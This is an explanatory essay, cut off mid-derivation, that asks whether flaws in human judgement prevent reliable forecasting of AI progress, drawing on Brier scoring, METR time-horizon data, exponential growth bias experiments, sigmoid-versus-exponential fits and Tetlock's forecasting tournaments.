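# Whether Limits on Human Cognition Prevent Reliable Forecasting of AI Trajectories

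## What would a reliable forecast of AI be?

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate, in dates or probabilities, the AI trajectory, meaning how the abilities, use and effects of AI systems will change over time. Some forecasters survey researchers. Others pool the estimates of many volunteers on public websites, build models from the growth of computing power, or assume that a measured past rate of change will continue, which is called trend extrapolation. Officials consult these forecasts when they set policy, as do investors and the heads of AI laboratories when they decide where to put money and staff.

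People have often misjudged how fast AI would advance. From that record some conclude that the human mind cannot forecast it, and that governments should therefore take precautions before anyone has shown that serious harm is likely. The argument has four steps:

1. Human judgement errs systematically about AI.
2. Nothing can correct these errors.
3. So no reliable forecast of AI exists.
4. So policy should be precautionary.

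Each step can fail separately. One step is the claim that forecasting errors are systematic. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, compared talk of an AI slowdown in September 2025 with the early weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists failed to follow an exponential trend that was already plain. His employer gains from belief in fast progress, and his analogy doesn't measure how wrong forecasts are. But if he is right, the errors run in a known direction, which makes them easier to correct, just as someone who knows that a clock runs ten minutes slow can still read the time from it. Evidence that the errors are systematic may therefore count against the claim that nothing can correct them.

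Reliable forecasts of AI could exist even if the flaws in human judgement cannot be corrected, because some forecasts depend very little on judgement. Reliable forecasts could also be impossible for a reason unrelated to human cognition, since even a flawless reasoner would fail to predict AI's development if it were governed by chance. Basing policy on the lack of reliable forecasts also requires a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and precaution is only one possible rule.

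### What the forecast is about

Whether a forecast of AI is reliable depends on whether it is about capabilities, adoption or consequences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, separates three stages: when a capability first exists, when people build it into widely used products, and when it begins to change productivity, jobs or security on a large scale. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

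The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity lagged first adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, so that interval may be a poor guide to AI. Still, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

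Reliability also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Over one year, a trend has little time to change, and the forecaster soon learns the answer. Over five years, the rate of progress can shift. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's internal work in 2026 and estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If that pace lasted, the progress forecast for five years at the old rate would take a little over two and a half. For forecasts decades ahead, there is no track record to inspect. Sarma and colleagues warn that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions does not guarantee accuracy on distant, vague ones. They rate trends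 in computing power as a robust signal and both specific arrival dates and economic forecasts as weak ones, though these ratings reflect a signal's consistency and independence, not its past accuracy.

### How to score a forecast

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Suppose that in January Anna gives an AI system a 10% chance of winning a certain mathematics prize by December, and Ben gives it 30%. If the system wins, Anna scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, so Ben does better. If it does not win, Anna does better, with 0.01 to Ben's 0.09.

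It is tempting to conclude that Ben knows more about AI. But events with a 10% chance do happen, one time in ten, and Anna may have had the odds exactly right. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the arithmetic. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, then

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

With a true chance of 10%, Anna's expected score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Anna lost on this question but would win over many like it. The formula also shows why the Brier score rewards honesty, since forecasters minimise their expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

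It can take hundreds of questions to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is always ten percentage points off, for events near even odds. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead, and after 400, about 2%. MacKay once won his department's World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

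Winning a forecasting tournament is weaker evidence of skill when there are many contestants. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants made errors that happened to match the outcomes. The effect is weaker when even the best contestants make sizeable errors, and Aldous concedes that his model leaves out the tendency of real forecasters, who read the same evidence, to make similar errors. Still, one famous correct call or blunder about AI shows very little about a pundit's skill.

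Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The pooled forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, scored 0.084 on the 568 resolved questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because everyone scores low on a set full of near-certainties. Scoring conventions also differ. MacKay puts a minus sign in front of the score, and some tournaments double the squared error.

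Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Checking this also takes many questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, one AI model seemed badly calibrated for forecasts between 50% and 60% because only three questions fell in that range and all three events happened.

Nor is calibration the whole of skill. A person who answers 50% to every question, in a set where half the events occur, has perfect calibration and tells nobody anything. MacKay splits the average Brier score into parts that make this visible. With lower scores as better, it is

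Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty depends only on how often events of this kind occur, so the forecaster cannot change it. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likelier events from less likely ones. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so a smaller value is better. The person who always says 50% has no calibration error and no resolution, so their score equals the uncertainty, 0.25.

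A forecaster with a good average score may be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones but still be overconfident. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that decisions that weigh a probability against costs need the probability itself to be accurate. Average scores can also undervalue skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) imagines 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only guesses at the coin flips averages about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but does somewhat better on the coin flips averages about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, even though the first would be more useful to anyone worried about an AI catastrophe.

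### How to measure what AI systems can do

A forecast of AI capabilities needs a way to measure them, usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 43% of them right in 2020, and GPT-4 got 86.4% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, close to human experts' score of roughly 90%. This leaves the test little room to measure further progress, a problem called saturation. Scores may also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data.

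METR's time horizon has no fixed top. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take; for some tasks it relies on estimates. The AI system then tries each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

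chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, and h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the system usually finishes them much sooner. It may still fail at many tasks of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so an employee who knows the project would often be quicker.

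Charts of the time horizon normally use a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor (one hour, ten hours, a hundred hours). Anything that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line, which makes the trend easy to see but can obscure how large the horizon becomes. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025, reaches about 35 hours after three years. If it doubles every four months, the rate in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it reaches 512 hours.

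Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons are not necessarily equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

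METR's measurements also become less reliable as AI systems improve. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some capabilities but weaker results where the work calls for judgement, with METR's staff finding none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The critic Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that AI systems handle far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trend implies. If he is right, someone could predict METR's trend exactly and still be badly wrong about what AI does in real work.

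### Why a forecast might fail

A cognitive limit is a shortcoming of human judgement that is either systematic or due to limited capacity. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave the classic account in the 1950s. He argued that people have too little information, time and mental computing power to find the best option, so they search until they find one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. Simon later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, whose two blades are the mind's capacities and the structure of the task. A shortcut that works well in one setting can therefore fail in another, and whether such shortcuts fail in forecasting AI has to be tested.

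Forecasters also have little data, a problem that even a perfect reasoner would face. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can check a forecaster's record of predicting it, and the time-horizon series starts only in 2019. Better measurement and more time would ease the shortage, but training in judgement would not.

Irreducible uncertainty is the part of forecast error that neither better reasoning nor any available data could remove. In Aldous's formula it is the term p(1 − p), which is part of Anna's expected score even when she knows the true odds. With AI it might come from an unexpected invention, a war, or the forecasts themselves, since people act on them. Sarma and colleagues recall that Moore's law, the observation that chips improve at a steady pace, became a target that the industry worked to meet. Nobody ever observes p, so we cannot tell from a bad score how much is due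 to the forecaster's error and how much to the world's randomness. The argument from cognitive limits depends on that distinction.

Questions also differ in how much of their uncertainty forecasters can express in numbers. Under risk, the possible outcomes have known probabilities, as in roulette. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, forecasters can list the outcomes but have no basis for assigning them probabilities. John Maynard Keynes's examples included the price of copper twenty years ahead. Deep uncertainty is a broader term for situations in which nobody can justify assigning probabilities or experts cannot agree on them. In intermediate cases, the evidence supports a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 10%, but nothing more precise. A question about next year's benchmark scores may be close to risk, while one about the effects of AI in 2060 is deeply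 uncertain.

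## How well do people extrapolate accelerating growth?

Schrittwieser's comparison with COVID-19 appeals to a well-known cognitive limit called exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation on how people judge AI progress, gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles every day. It has infected less than 1% of the world's population on day 27 and everyone a week later.

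The usual explanation is that people add where they should multiply. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, economists who studied the bias in household finance, defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*). Suppose a debt of $100 grows by 20% a year. Someone who adds the first year's $20 every year will expect the debt to be $300 after ten years, but it will be $619. The error is small when growth is slow or lasts only a year or two.

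### The size of the error

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria began this line of research in 1975 by asking people to forecast pollution. According to Meikle, people's forecasts were far too low whether they saw the figures in a table or a graph. Wagenaar's work with Timmers in 1978 and 1979 had similar results. Later researchers found the same error in guesses about retirement savings.

In his own test, Meikle asked 455 Americans to imagine putting $1 in a bank and to guess, without calculating, what it would be worth after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six annual growth rates. At 10%, 61% of people guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50%, all 82 people guessed too low for year 40. The right answer was about $11 million, and the median guess, inferred from Meikle's figures, was about $135.

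Pure addition would have given $21. So people do sense that growth speeds up, but they raise their guesses by far too little. The test measures only unaided intuition, since Meikle told participants not to use a calculator or scratch paper. A professional forecaster would avoid this mistake by using a spreadsheet. The bias matters most for people who react to a trend without calculating where it leads, which may include many of the officials and journalists Schrittwieser had in mind.

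The pandemic let researchers test the bias on a process that people were living through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Americans guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days, from 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line and understated the growth over those days by 45.7%. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, which shows that people had misjudged the shape of the curve rather than simply playing down the virus. In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the experiment in November 2020 with German students, a group they thought unlikely to show the bias, and found it about as strong.

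### Does the bias carry over to AI?

People who misjudge compound interest won't necessarily misjudge AI progress in the same way, because the experimenter tells them the growth rate in the bank-account question, and nobody can tell them the rate for AI.

In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 Americans when computers would be able to do various tasks, four of which computers had already done. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, though an AI system called Libratus had beaten four of them earlier that year. The median for identifying types of cancer was 2030, though Meikle says computers first did this in 2016. Depending on the task, 5% to 15% of respondents said "never". Meikle attributes these answers to exponential growth bias. But people who hadn't followed the news about AI would have given the same answers, whatever they believed about its rate of growth.

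Another of his studies went against his hypothesis. He asked 388 Americans one of two questions that researchers had earlier put to AI experts. Some were asked when there would be an even chance of a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. The others were asked when there would be an even chance of a computer that could pass for human in an hour of typed conversation. They said 2030, compared with 2040 for the experts. If ordinary people assumed steady growth and experts assumed accelerating growth, the public's dates should have been later. The comparison is loose because the experts had answered four to eight years earlier, but it doesn't support the idea that the public expects slower progress than specialists do.

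### Forecasts that people would rather not believe

People may also underestimate AI because they dislike where it is heading. Psychologists call this tendency to reach the conclusions one wants motivated reasoning. In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Meikle and Bonner examined both this explanation and exponential growth bias in two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they concluded that exponential growth bias causes people to underestimate AI, and that people reject the unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves.

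The university's article also shows how easy it is to get large numbers wrong. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much.

Meikle's dissertation contains an earlier experiment on the same idea, with 802 participants. They first chose a statement about how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and then a yearly rate at which computers improve, from 1% to 250%. They then saw what their two answers implied after 50 years. For example, someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year saw that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with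 the implied result averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 participants who chose a rate of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

All four averages lie above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people on the whole leaned slightly towards accepting what their answers implied, and "reject" is too strong a word for these results. The choice of species explained about 1% of the variation in agreement, and about 3% among those who chose fast growth. The two groups also judged different claims. Someone who thinks computers have overtaken chimpanzees but not humans will get a far larger multiple for chimpanzees, and may find that multiple easier or harder to believe just because of its size.

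A cleaner test used statements that differed only in their endings. Meikle told 639 people that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most tasks that humans can do today. One group read only that, a second also read that this would free people to pursue their passions, and a third that it would create mass unemployment. Each group rated this and three similar statements. Average agreement was 4.16 for the plain versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. Some drop would be logical, because adding a claim makes a statement less likely to be true, but the pleasant endings also added a claim and agreement barely changed. Motivated reasoning is therefore a plausible explanation, though some participants may have had economic reasons to doubt that automation leads to mass unemployment.

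Meikle also expected the two biases to reinforce each other, so that people would misjudge fast growth most when its results were bad. An experiment with 909 people found no clear sign of this. People were less willing to accept forecasts with faster growth, but this may be because those forecasts allowed much less time for the predicted event to happen. The slow-growth forecast had machines taking over essentially all jobs by 4516, and the fast one by 2055.

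People also seem slow to revise their views when simply told that AI is close. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which Menon and Zhang gave groups of Americans different arrival dates for AI that would threaten jobs. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was distant. Wishful thinking could explain this result, but so could ordinary distrust of a forecast in a questionnaire.

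### What reduces the bias

People can know about the bias and still show it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* asked people to estimate the spread of a fast-growing disease and then to say how they thought others had done. Among people who had worked from a daily growth rate, 83% believed that others would guess too low, as did 91% of those who had worked from a doubling time. Both groups still showed the bias in their own estimates.

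Presenting the growth differently helps more. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group read that cases were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The true answers imply that both groups started from 974 cases and looked 30 days ahead. Between 102 and 116 people answered each question.

| Question | Median guess from growth rate | Median guess from doubling time | True answer |
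|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
| Cases after fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Cases avoided by slowing the fast growth to the slow rate | 8,600 | 82,000 | about 985,000 |

When growth was fast, expressing it as doubling times cut the share of biased answers from 90% to 67% and raised the median guess from 1.5% of the true number to 26%. Most people still guessed far too low. They did worst when asked how much slowing the growth would help, the question that matters most for deciding whether to act early. Even with doubling times, the median guess was about a twelfth of the real benefit.

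Doubling times probably help because they turn a percentage into something people can count. A number that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, which multiplies it by about 1,000. The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends memorising the effect of ten doublings along with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth per period to get the approximate number of periods per doubling. At 9% a day, the rule gives a doubling time of eight days. He also suggests writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens, since people readily forget how far off they were.

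Charts with a logarithmic scale also help. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, had people extend epidemic curves. Their estimates were much more accurate on logarithmic charts than on ordinary ones, and were on target when growth rates were around 31%. On ordinary charts, people did worst when the epidemic was already well advanced. But an experiment by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, summarised in the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, found that people made more mistakes describing what a logarithmic chart showed, while ordinary charts misled them about the future. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems. A brief lesson also reduced the bias among Jäckle and Ettensperger's students, who then approved more of contact restrictions.

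### A worked example

Readers of METR's time-horizon charts have both aids, doubling times and a logarithmic scale. We can use three of METR's measurements to check whether these would have been enough. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released 713 days later, in February 2025, had one of 60 minutes. A forecaster with only these two figures might have tried to predict the horizon of the best model 346 days later, in early February 2026.

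A person who adds would draw a straight line:

60 + (60 − 3.5) × 346/713 ≈ 87 minutes.

A person who multiplies would assume a constant doubling time. The horizon had grown about 17-fold in 713 days, which means that it doubled every 174 days or so, and 346 days is almost exactly two more doublings:

60 × (60/3.5)^(346/713) ≈ 240 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, was measured at about 719 minutes, or 12 hours. The straight-line forecast was about an eighth of that, and the forecast that assumed a constant doubling time was about a third. Eliminating exponential growth bias would therefore have brought the forecast much closer, but it would still have been too low by a factor of about three.

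The second forecast failed because the growth rate had changed. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early 2026 update, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The forecaster's two data points lie on either side of that change, so the line through them averages the old rate with the new one. The post's author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

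This fit uses two points, each with a wide margin of error. METR also revised its method in March 2026, so figures from before and after are not strictly comparable. But small changes to the inputs make little difference. Fithian puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes instead of 3.5, which lowers the second forecast to about 223. Even if the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 were double the true value, both forecasts would still have been too low.

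### Growth that levels off

Most experiments on exponential growth bias tell people how fast something grows and assume that it will keep growing at that rate, but real growth doesn't. At 26% a day, 974 cases of a disease would exceed the world's population in about ten weeks, so someone who multiplied perfectly but ignored when the growth would end would make an absurd forecast. Epidemics slow down as they run out of people to infect, and their total case counts follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Technologies can do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at around 3,500 km/h. In such a case, a person biased towards straight lines would forecast more accurately than one who extrapolated the exponential correctly, though only by luck.

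The dispute over AI is therefore partly about arithmetic and partly about when growth will slow. Schrittwieser, who worked on the game-playing system AlphaGo at DeepMind before joining Anthropic, published his post on 27 September 2025. PPC Land reports that he backed his comparison with several evaluations in which AI was still improving exponentially. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, a researcher at METR, called the exponential trend extremely robust.

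Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data support a plateau about as well. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models:

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^−(a + b × release date)).

The curve steepens until its inflection point, at half its ceiling, and then flattens. METR had placed any inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so their curve implied a ceiling not much above four and a half hours.

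They measured fit by mean squared error, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they concede that the comparison is not like for like. METR fits its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a two-minute horizon and a two-hour one. Squared error in the horizon itself depends almost entirely on the few longest horizons, and they had fitted the sigmoid to minimise it. They also scored the sigmoid on the same 15 points that they had fitted it to.

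The forecast soon failed. Astral Codex Ten shows that the next model after the analysis departed from the sigmoid, and the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice the implied ceiling. METR had changed some of its tasks by then, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The essay compares the mistake with the United Nations' repeated projections that countries' falling birth rates would soon level off, when they kept falling at the same pace. Forecasters who know that a trend must end can be too quick to conclude from the latest data that it is ending.

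There is still a case for forecasting a plateau. A commenter in the forum debate *all exponentials are eventually s curves* points out that growth always ends, and that a sigmoid forecast goes wrong in a specific way, so the forecaster can learn where the reasoning failed. An exponential will also break down eventually, but it doesn't indicate when.

Ge and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on their failed first curve. They model an AI system's ability as the product of two parts, the basic language model and the later training that teaches it to reason step by step. Each part follows its own sigmoid. A newer part can be growing steeply when an older one flattens, so the product may look exponential for years although no single technology grows that way. They estimate that the basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass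 its own in June 2026, after which growth would level off without a further breakthrough. A later version of the paper has a bolder title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but makes much the same argument that the data do not support exponential growth and that the inflection point has already passed. Its stated goal is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast.

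On this account, anyone who forecasts continued exponential growth is assuming that new breakthroughs will keep coming. They have come often enough over the past decade to make that assumption reasonable. They are also hard to predict, a point foxphilip makes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* about the step to reasoning models. Another breakthrough could speed up progress, and the lack of one could just as easily slow it down.

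This is where Schrittwieser's comparison with COVID-19 is weakest. Epidemiologists understood why cases were multiplying, and could estimate when the virus would run short of people to infect. Nobody has an equivalent account of why AI improves as it does or what would stop it. For a process that forecasters don't understand at all, Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In one common version, the chance that a trend that is T years old lasts at least another s years is

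T / (T + s).

The essay applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape. On METR's measure, the growth rate changed in about 2024, so the current trend is only about two years old, and the rule gives even odds that the rate will change again within the next two years. It does not predict whether growth would speed up or slow down. If the trend is instead AI's rapid improvement as a whole, and that began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 7/9 (78%) chance of continuing for two more years.

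## What does forecasting research show about human error?

Forecasters can avoid exponential growth bias by calculating, but they may still make other errors. The best evidence on how accurately people forecast when they try comes from politics and economics, where psychologists have collected forecasts since the 1980s and compared them with what happened.

### Expert Political Judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking specialists to predict political and economic events, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on topics such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points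 among them according to their likelihood. For example, the outcomes for economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) points out that the book showed experts struggling to beat specialists from other fields, and to beat the simple rules on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The book did not show that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, as reviewers often claimed. People with less expertise did worse still, according to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert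 Political Judgment*. The book had no data on forecasts more than five years ahead, so it did not show that they are worthless.

The average also combines two groups of experts who performed differently. Tetlock called those who explained events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions "foxes". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did better and sometimes narrowly beat the simple rules as well.

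Simple mechanical rules beat the experts, which suggests that the political events were partly predictable and that the experts could have forecast them more accurately.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock later looked for ways to achieve that accuracy. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, most of them between a month and a year away. The organisers picked questions for which a reasonable probability would lie between 10% and 90%, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for membership of the European Union by the end of 2011. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers,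 recruited thousands of volunteers. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the project won every year by a wide margin.

At the end of each year, the project selected the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and grouped them into teams for the next year. Aldous's simulated tournaments showed that a top score can be luck. But lucky forecasters would have slipped back towards the average on new questions, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row.

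The project also ran experiments on its other volunteers. It randomly assigned some to a tutorial that told them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several predictions, and watch for overconfidence. It also randomly assigned some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts online. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compared the groups' average individual Brier scores 30 days before each question closed.

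| Comparison | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Teams, for untrained people | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Teams, for trained people | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Superforecasters, compared with trained teams | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The rows cover different sets of questions, between 87 and 191 of them, so small differences between rows mean little.

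These scores depend partly on how easy the questions were. Satopää and colleagues recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and they estimate that about 19% of the changes happened. Someone who always gave change a probability of zero would have scored about 0.19, and someone who knew the 19% figure in advance and gave it every time would have scored about 0.15. Untrained people working alone did no better than always predicting no change, much like Tetlock's experts two decades earlier. Trained teams did slightly better than someone who always answered 19%, and the superforecasters' score was about half that person's.

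The gap between superforecasters and trained teams is too large to dismiss, but it has several causes. Superforecasters had more talent or more motivation to begin with, and they also gained from working with one another. Tetlock and colleagues estimate the improvement at 8–12% from training and 25–40% from selecting superforecasters, and they note that both figures come from short-range forecasts.

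The effect of frequent updating is harder to isolate. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) lists how often people revised their forecasts among the main predictors of accuracy, together with deliberation time, open-mindedness and cognitive ability. But the researchers assigned training and teams at random and only observed how often people updated, so frequent updating may partly be a sign of diligence. The scoring also favours frequent updating, because the project carried each forecast forward until the forecaster changed it. Someone who stopped paying attention in March was still scored on their March forecast in June.

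Even superforecasters tended to push small probabilities too close to zero in the last ten days or so before a question closed. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters did this because they wanted to win. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5%. If that belief is right, the lower figure scores slightly better 95% of the time and worse the other 5%, and its average score is worse. Someone who mainly wants to finish first may still think the gamble worthwhile.

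### Bias, noise and missing information

A forecaster can go wrong by leaning in one direction, by being erratic, or by not knowing enough. Satopää and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who always gives the right answer, 25%, will average a Brier score of 0.1875.

If the forecaster learns the result of the first toss before answering, she can say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head. This information improves her average score to 0.125. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% on every round, which is always too high. This bias worsens the score to about 0.20. Noise is error with no consistent direction. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first of the two will also say 0% or 50%, but his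 answers will have no connection with the outcome. They average 25%, so he has no bias, but his score worsens to 0.25.

Researchers can use a statistical model to separate bias from noise across many forecasts by many people, but not in a single forecast, because bias moves the average while noise spreads the answers out. In each of their comparisons, Satopää and colleagues attribute roughly half of the less accurate group's Brier score to noise, a quarter to bias and a quarter to missing information.

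In Satopää and colleagues' model, full information means omniscience, which includes knowing about causes that have not happened yet. The quarter for missing information therefore contains all the irreducible uncertainty as well as whatever a better-informed person would have known. The components also interact, so Satopää and colleagues averaged over every order in which one could remove them. The resulting shares divide responsibility among the components but don't show what any one remedy would achieve. In the coin game, a forecaster with neither bias nor noise still scores 0.1875 if she knows nothing about the tosses. Noise in the model also includes overconfidence, which many psychologists would call a bias, and it may include systematic effects that the model fails to represent.

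The project's designers meant the training to reduce biases, but according to the model, almost all of its benefit for people working alone came from lower noise. Superforecasters had less noise, less bias and more information than trained teams, and noise made up about half of the difference. Satopää and colleagues now think that discipline may matter more than creativity, whereas earlier accounts had praised superforecasters for spotting clues that others missed.

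Most groups gave change too high a probability, whereas exponential growth bias makes people expect too little of it. So we can't assume that human forecasters always underestimate how much the world will change. Superforecasters had hardly any bias in either direction 30 days before the questions closed, which suggests that people can overcome this sort of error, unlike an optical illusion.

### Why averaging helps and where it stops

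If much of people's error is noise, then averaging many forecasts should remove a lot of it, because some people guess too high when others guess too low. How much it removes depends on how similar their errors are. Suppose that n forecasters each have an error with variance s², and that any two of their errors have correlation r. The variance of the average error adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n²:

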